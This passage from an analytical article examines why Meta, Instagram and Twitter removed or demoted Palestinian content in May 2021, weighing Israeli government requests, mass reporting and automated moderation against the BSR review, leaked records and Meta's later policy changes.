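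At least one prominent case had a different cause. On Tuesday 11 May, Twitter restricted the account of Mariam Barghouti, a Palestinian-American writer who was reporting on protests in the West Bank. The message on her profile cited Twitter's media policy, not spam, according to Vice's *Twitter Said It Restricted Palestinian Writer's Account by Accident*. Twitter reversed the restriction and said it had made a mistake, but refused to say what it had flagged, according to Gizmodo's *Twitter Censors, Then Uncensors Palestinian Journalist*.

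### Reshared stories and the loss of viewers

Other users' posts stayed up, but fewer people saw them. At the end of May, after a group of employees had complained about the treatment of pro-Palestinian content, Instagram announced a change to how it ranked stories. Lyons (2021) reports in *Instagram making changes to its algorithm* that Instagram had usually shown original stories ahead of reshared posts and would now give both equal weight. According to Dazed's *Instagram alters algorithm after accusations of pro-Palestine censorship*, a spokesperson said the old ranking had applied to every reshared post, whatever its subject.

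In *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works*, published on 8 June, Mosseri (2021) wrote that Instagram had favoured original stories because users consistently said they preferred them. But people reshare much more during big events, he wrote, from the World Cup to social unrest, and they had expected their reshared stories to reach more viewers than they did, so Instagram stopped favouring original ones.

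Middle East Eye's *Instagram changes algorithm amid claims of anti-Palestinian bias* pointed out that the old ranking was a policy, not a glitch. It was unrelated to the faulty update, so repairing the update would not have brought the viewers back. Users who heard that Instagram had fixed the problem, and then saw few people watching their reshared stories, had good reason to distrust the company.

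BSR later disclosed another cause. In May, Meta had introduced temporary "break-the-glass" measures for Israel and Palestine, which reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content to lower the risk that posts would lead to violence. Mosseri's article did not mention these measures, and Human Rights Watch wrote as late as October 2021 that Facebook had publicly acknowledged no special measure for the conflict except a "special operations center". BSR calls the measures "content-neutral" and doesn't say how much they reduced anyone's audience. But under such a rule, people who relied on others to share their videos stood to lose the most viewers. They would not have known, because Meta did not notify users when it placed their posts lower in feeds.

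None of these explanations covers the posts that Instagram removed under a named rule. Besides the photograph of the building, Human Rights Watch found that Instagram had removed a political cartoon and a screenshot of New York Times opinion headlines as "hate speech or symbols". Instagram restored all three after complaints. According to Dwoskin and De Vynck, a group of 30 Facebook employees had filed at least 80 reports of mistaken removals, many of them about protest images that software had labelled as harassment or bullying. Such mistakes are technical in a sense, but they come from how the company's systems ordinarily apply its rules, so fixing one faulty update or block list would not prevent them. In June 2021, Human Rights Watch asked Facebook about its moderation practices, but Facebook did not answer any of its specific questions.

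Some mistakes also affected users after their posts had been restored or were no longer in the news. BSR found that false strikes had made users' accounts less visible, and that the strikes remained in place if a user had not appealed. It recommended that Meta tell users exactly how a post had broken a rule, partly to help them write better appeals. In December 2025, Meta (2025) maintained that it already did this in the vast majority of cases and said it was not prioritizing the rest.

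## Nashif's account of the causes, tested against internal records

In the Arab News interview of 11 May 2021, Nashif blamed the removals on Israel's requests to the platforms, which he said led to voluntary takedowns, and on "armies of trolls" who used the Act.IL app to report posts in bulk. He also blamed the platforms' automated removal of posts by keyword. He told The National that moderation worked badly in the global south because it was "pretty much built on the experience of Americans", and that occupation or conflict made moderation much more complicated.

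Nashif made his argument without access to Meta's internal records. Leaked documents, an Oversight Board decision and the BSR review have since disclosed part of those records. The evidence is good for automation as a cause, partial for state requests and thin for mass reporting.

### Israeli requests

Israeli security agencies send posts to the Cyber Unit, which picks those it believes break a platform's rules and asks the platform to remove them. Auslender's *Who gets to define incitement?* (2021) explains that the unit does this when the author is unknown or isn't an Israeli citizen, and so is beyond the reach of the usual court order. On 12 April 2021, less than a month before the Sheikh Jarrah removals, Israel's Supreme Court rejected petitions to declare the practice unlawful, according to the Library of Congress' *Israel* (2021).

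The unit made 2,241 requests in 2016, 12,351 in 2017 and 14,283 in 2018, according to official reports cited by The National. Auslender gives 19,606 for 2019 and says the platforms granted 90% of them. The National attributed a 90% rate to Facebook alone, but Human Rights Watch (2021) says the official figure covers all platforms. A rate this high could mean that the unit mostly picks clear violations, or that the platforms check its requests carelessly. Someone would have to look at the posts to find out which.

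In the first ten days of the Gaza war the unit made more than 1,500 requests. Auslender lists how the platforms had responded by late May:

| Platform | Requests | Share granted so far |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 502 | 61% |
| TikTok | 350 | 91% |
| Instagram | 190 | 45% |
| Twitter | 185 | 81% |
| Telegram | 14 | 50% |

Auslender took the lower rates as a sign of growing reluctance to comply. But the State Attorney's Office said that refusals were negligible and that about 30% of requests were still unanswered. The table shows that the five platforms together had granted about 70%, which fits this explanation, so they seem to have been slow to answer rather than unwilling to comply.

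Facebook and Instagram had therefore granted about 390 requests, and a single request can cover hundreds of posts. Yet Instagram had told The National that it removed no content as a result of a government request. Instagram said this in the first days of the crisis, before most of these requests, so it may have been true at the time. Whether it was true may also depend on what "as a result" means. Meta says it judges a post by its own rules, whoever reported it, so it can attribute the removal to the rules even if nobody would have reviewed the post without the request.

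Facebook's other answers were no more informative about voluntary takedowns. Its spokesman Andy Stone told BuzzFeed News that there was no special process for Israel, but he described only how the company handles posts that break a country's law without breaking Facebook's own rules. When the Oversight Board (2021) asked about official and unofficial Israeli requests during the conflict, Facebook replied that it had received no valid legal request about the one post under review, and declined to say more. Twitter answered more directly, telling Dwoskin and De Vynck that the Israeli authorities had nothing to do with its spam filter problem.

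State requests led to removals during the war, and Benny Gantz was pressing Facebook for faster responses when he met Clegg on 13 May. It is not known how many of 7amleh's 500 cases began with a state request. The State Attorney's Office said it had made no requests about journalistic publications, but outsiders can't check this without the list of requests. For the removals of 6 to 9 May, before the war, Auslender's figures don't even include the number of requests.

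Meta's regular public figures don't help test Nashif's account. Meta's *Israel* page counts only items the company restricted under local law, and gives 13 for one reporting period and 17 for another. In 2021 the company promised to publish how many posts each government asked it to remove and how many it removed under its own rules. In December 2025 it was still working on the system for logging these requests.

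Most of what is known about later requests comes from Israeli officials and leaks. According to Israel National News, the unit sent Facebook about 3,300 complaints in three weeks during a wave of attacks in Israel in spring 2022, and the company removed about 87% of the items. Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* (2025) used internal data from whistleblowers to report that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's requests since 7 October 2023 and removed more than 90,000 posts, in 30 seconds on average. Each request linked to about 15 items and repeated the same text about the October attack, without describing the items. Human moderators almost always review government requests, but the whistleblowers said Meta skipped this step for Israel. Only 1.3% of the requests concerned users in Israel.

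The article's claim that Israel "directly orchestrated" the wider crackdown goes beyond these data. Over the same period, Meta's expanded automated takedowns affected an estimated 38.8 million additional posts, more than 400 for every post it removed at Israel's request. Drop Site News says the two are connected because decisions on requests become training data for Meta's AI, which then treats similar posts the same way. This is plausible, and it would mean that Nashif's first cause contributes to his third, but the article doesn't measure the effect. Meta (2025) replied that it strongly disagreed with the allegations and did not take content down "simply because someone tells us to".

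In June 2026, The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* reported that Israel had asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Ayatollah Khamenei, supported Iran's attacks or showed where its missiles had hit. In some cases the State Attorney's Office claimed only that a post broke Meta's rules, not that it broke Israeli law. The requests reused the wording about the October attack. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thought this suggested that Israel did not expect Meta to review them very carefully. Meta granted some requests, but according to one source it had so far declined to impose a blanket ban on images of war damage in Israel. Its spokesman said that anyone can report content and that there was nothing unusual or improper about the requests.

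Israeli interests also had advocates on Meta's staff. Jordana Cutler, a former adviser to Benjamin Netanyahu, became the company's policy chief for Israel, and said in 2020 that she represented Israel in the company's weekly meetings about its rules. Two former employees told BuzzFeed News that Israeli members of the policy team often pressed moderation staff over takedowns, and that Palestinians had no real equivalent on the team. Stone said the company had since given a policy employee responsibility for Palestine and Jordan. The Intercept's *Meta’s Israel Policy Chief Tried to Suppress Pro-Palestinian Instagram Posts* (2024) reported from internal discussions that Cutler had repeatedly flagged posts by Students for Justice in Palestine, an American campus group. Those posts date from the war that began in 2023, so they are only indirect evidence about May 2021.

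### Mass reporting and Act.IL

Act.IL openly advertised the kind of activity Nashif complained about. According to Arab News, the app's users were told they would "be able to remove inciting content from social media" and join pro-Israel campaigns. But this doesn't show how many reports they sent in May 2021, or whether those reports led to any removals.

The closest thing to evidence is a Facebook document dated 17 May 2021, reported by BuzzFeed News. In the preceding week, people in Israel had made nearly 155,000 reports under the company's terrorism rules, more than in any other country, although Israel had only 5.8 million Facebook users. They had also made about 550,000 reports under the rules on violence and hate, the third-highest number in the world. An employee calculated that Israel had just over twice as many users as the Palestinian territories but had sent ten times as many terrorism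 reports, which is nearly five times as many per user.

These numbers could have come from an organised campaign or from ordinary people reporting what they saw during a week of rocket attacks. The document doesn't show which, and the published figures don't include how many reports led to a removal.

Facebook's statistics suggest that user reports mattered less than Nashif thought. According to company figures quoted by Human Rights Watch, automated tools found 99.7% of the material that Facebook and Instagram acted on under the dangerous organisations policy from April to June 2021 before anyone reported it. For hate speech, the share was 97.6% on Facebook and 95.1% on Instagram. These figures are worldwide, and the share may have been lower for Palestinian posts because both the state and volunteers were searching them for violations, but most removals under these rules probably still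 began with software.

BSR's list of possible root causes doesn't include organised reporting. The 2026 study of 7amleh's complaints includes one clear case of it, which shows that it happens, but not that it explains a large part of the removals in 2021.

### Automated moderation and the BSR review

The BSR review followed a recommendation by the Oversight Board in a case where people, not software, had decided to remove a post. On 10 May 2021, a Facebook user in Egypt shared an Al Jazeera post about the ultimatum from Hamas's military wing and added one word, "Ooh". Two human reviewers judged that this broke the dangerous organisations policy, although Al Jazeera's original post stayed up. Facebook couldn't explain their decision because it didn't require moderators to record their reasons. 7amleh pointed out that Facebook restored the user's post only after the Board had taken the case.

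The Board asked for an independent examination of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when it used automation. Meta had already begun planning one. From September 2021 to April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, reviewed individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine.

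BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also automatically detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations and its use of a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

If Meta searches one language harder than another, it can make more mistakes per user in that language even when its decisions are equally accurate in both. Suppose it removes 100 posts for every thousand Arabic speakers and 20 for every thousand Hebrew speakers, and one removal in ten is wrong in both languages. Every thousand Arabic speakers then lose ten harmless posts, and every thousand Hebrew speakers lose two.

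BSR thought accuracy was probably worse in Arabic too. Palestinian Arabic is less common than some other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand it. The classifiers would then have learned those reviewers' mistakes. Hebrew reviewers were much more likely to know both the language and the context. On peak days there were up to ten times as many cases as normal, and staff told BSR there were too few reviewers in either language.

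Facebook employees had noticed the problem during the war, and the group that had reported mistaken removals also wrote an open letter about over-enforcement. According to BuzzFeed News, they found that a "large majority" of the reversals they won corrected false positives from automated systems, especially for hate speech. James Mitchell, the vice president in charge of moderation, told staff that Facebook had "not identified any ongoing systemic issues" and that its classifiers were highly precise. Both claims can be true of a classifier's overall results while it does badly on one dialect, but BSR's findings support the employees.

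Keywords were part of the problem, as Nashif had said. The block list hid the Al-Aqsa hashtag, and an internal post showed that automated systems and moderators had also deleted some 470 posts that mentioned Al-Aqsa. Dwoskin and De Vynck report another likely case from Sada Social. Facebook took down a father's birthday greeting to his baby son, Qassam, and Sada Social assumed that the name had triggered a filter for Hamas's Qassam Brigades, but Facebook didn't comment.

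Human Rights Watch documented restrictions that are hard to explain by any rule. On 24 May 2021, Instagram put a sensitive-content warning on a story by Mohammed El-Kurd that showed an Israeli police truck. Four months later, the same picture was still on another user's feed without a warning. Facebook said one image can trigger a warning on a whole set, and Human Rights Watch couldn't see the other images in the set. It also couldn't confirm that every reported restriction was unjustified, because Facebook would not discuss individual cases.

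Some posts were removed or lost viewers because of deliberate policy. Besides limiting the reach of reshared posts, Meta declared Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location" on 23 April and extended the designation to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza on 13 May. In such places it restricts calls to bring weapons and applies its rule on veiled threats more strictly. Its dangerous organisations policy had no exception for praising what a listed group did as a government, so a resident of Gaza who praised the Hamas authorities for repairing a road could break it. BSR noted that this policy carried particularly steep penalties, which made false strikes under it more damaging.

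Nashif's remark about American experience seems most accurate here. BSR observed that official terrorist lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups, and Meta used the US list. Meta says US law limits what it can allow. Human Rights Watch disputes this, arguing that, as far as is publicly known, the law doesn't forbid listed groups from using free platforms.

### Bias in both directions

BSR found no evidence that Meta or individual employees had deliberately treated people differently because of their nationality or religion. It did find several cases of unintentional bias, where rules or systems that looked neutral had worse effects on Palestinians and Arabic speakers.

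7amleh and dozens of other groups welcomed most of the review but rejected this distinction. In a joint statement on Human Rights Watch's website, they argued that Meta had heard about the problem for years, so "the unintentional became intentional". This is a reasonable argument about responsibility, since a company that knows about a harm and leaves it in place has made a choice. But the groups use "intentional" differently from BSR, and their argument doesn't show that anyone set out to silence Palestinians.

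The groups also said that BSR had underestimated the role of the Israeli government. BSR recommended that Meta publish the number of government requests, but its report does not give that number or estimate how many removals resulted from the requests. The report therefore neither confirms nor refutes Nashif's account of state requests.

Meta also left up material it should have removed. BSR found incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas still online, as well as hate speech against Palestinians, Arab Israelis and Jews. Meta under-enforced its rules more on Hebrew posts, mainly because it had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before May. People BSR interviewed said right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to coordinate attacks. Mistaken removals also affected Israeli accounts, and Jewish activists complained, as Palestinians did, that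 Facebook censored their side and spared the other, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The comparison between the languages is seriously limited because BSR had no independent figure for how many posts in Israel and Palestine broke the rules. It therefore couldn't say how many posts should have been removed in either language. It also had no data on whether Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules at different rates. The underlying figures came from Meta and remain unpublished because BSR judged them not good enough for formal disclosure. BSR states that its report is not an audit. The direction of its main finding is credible, since internal data, individual cases and interviews all supported it, but the size of the difference between the languages is unknown.

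### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022 Meta agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, and promised to study six. It refused one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta added that publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings.

In its final update, in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented. This count is generous, because four were already in place before the review, according to Meta, and its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. For example, BSR had asked for more staff to handle urgent reports from governments and partners such as 7amleh. Meta marked this as complete after clarifying what the channels were for and improving the reporting tools. One recommendation, on government requests, is still in progress. Meta has dropped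 the other four, including a proposal to measure how common antisemitic, Islamophobic and similar attacks are.

Some of the changes directly address the causes of the 2021 removals. In February 2023, according to Meta, Facebook began limiting an account's features at the seventh strike instead of the second. In 2024 Meta replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and allowed more political discussion of them, for instance about elections and peace agreements. It also stopped giving strikes for some unclear references. In November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to a moderator likely to understand it.

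Meta announced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech in September 2022 and marked the recommendation to build one as complete a year later. In October 2024, 7amleh, ARTICLE 19 and ten other signatories wrote in *Israel and Palestine* (2024) that the work was still incomplete and that inflammatory Hebrew speech was "running rampant". They asked Meta to publish the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and its recall, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags. A classifier with low recall would leave much of the 2021 problem in place.

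The December 2025 update doesn't mention the Hebrew classifier. It says Meta expects the new dialect system to reduce errors in Arabic, but gives no error rates from before or after the change.
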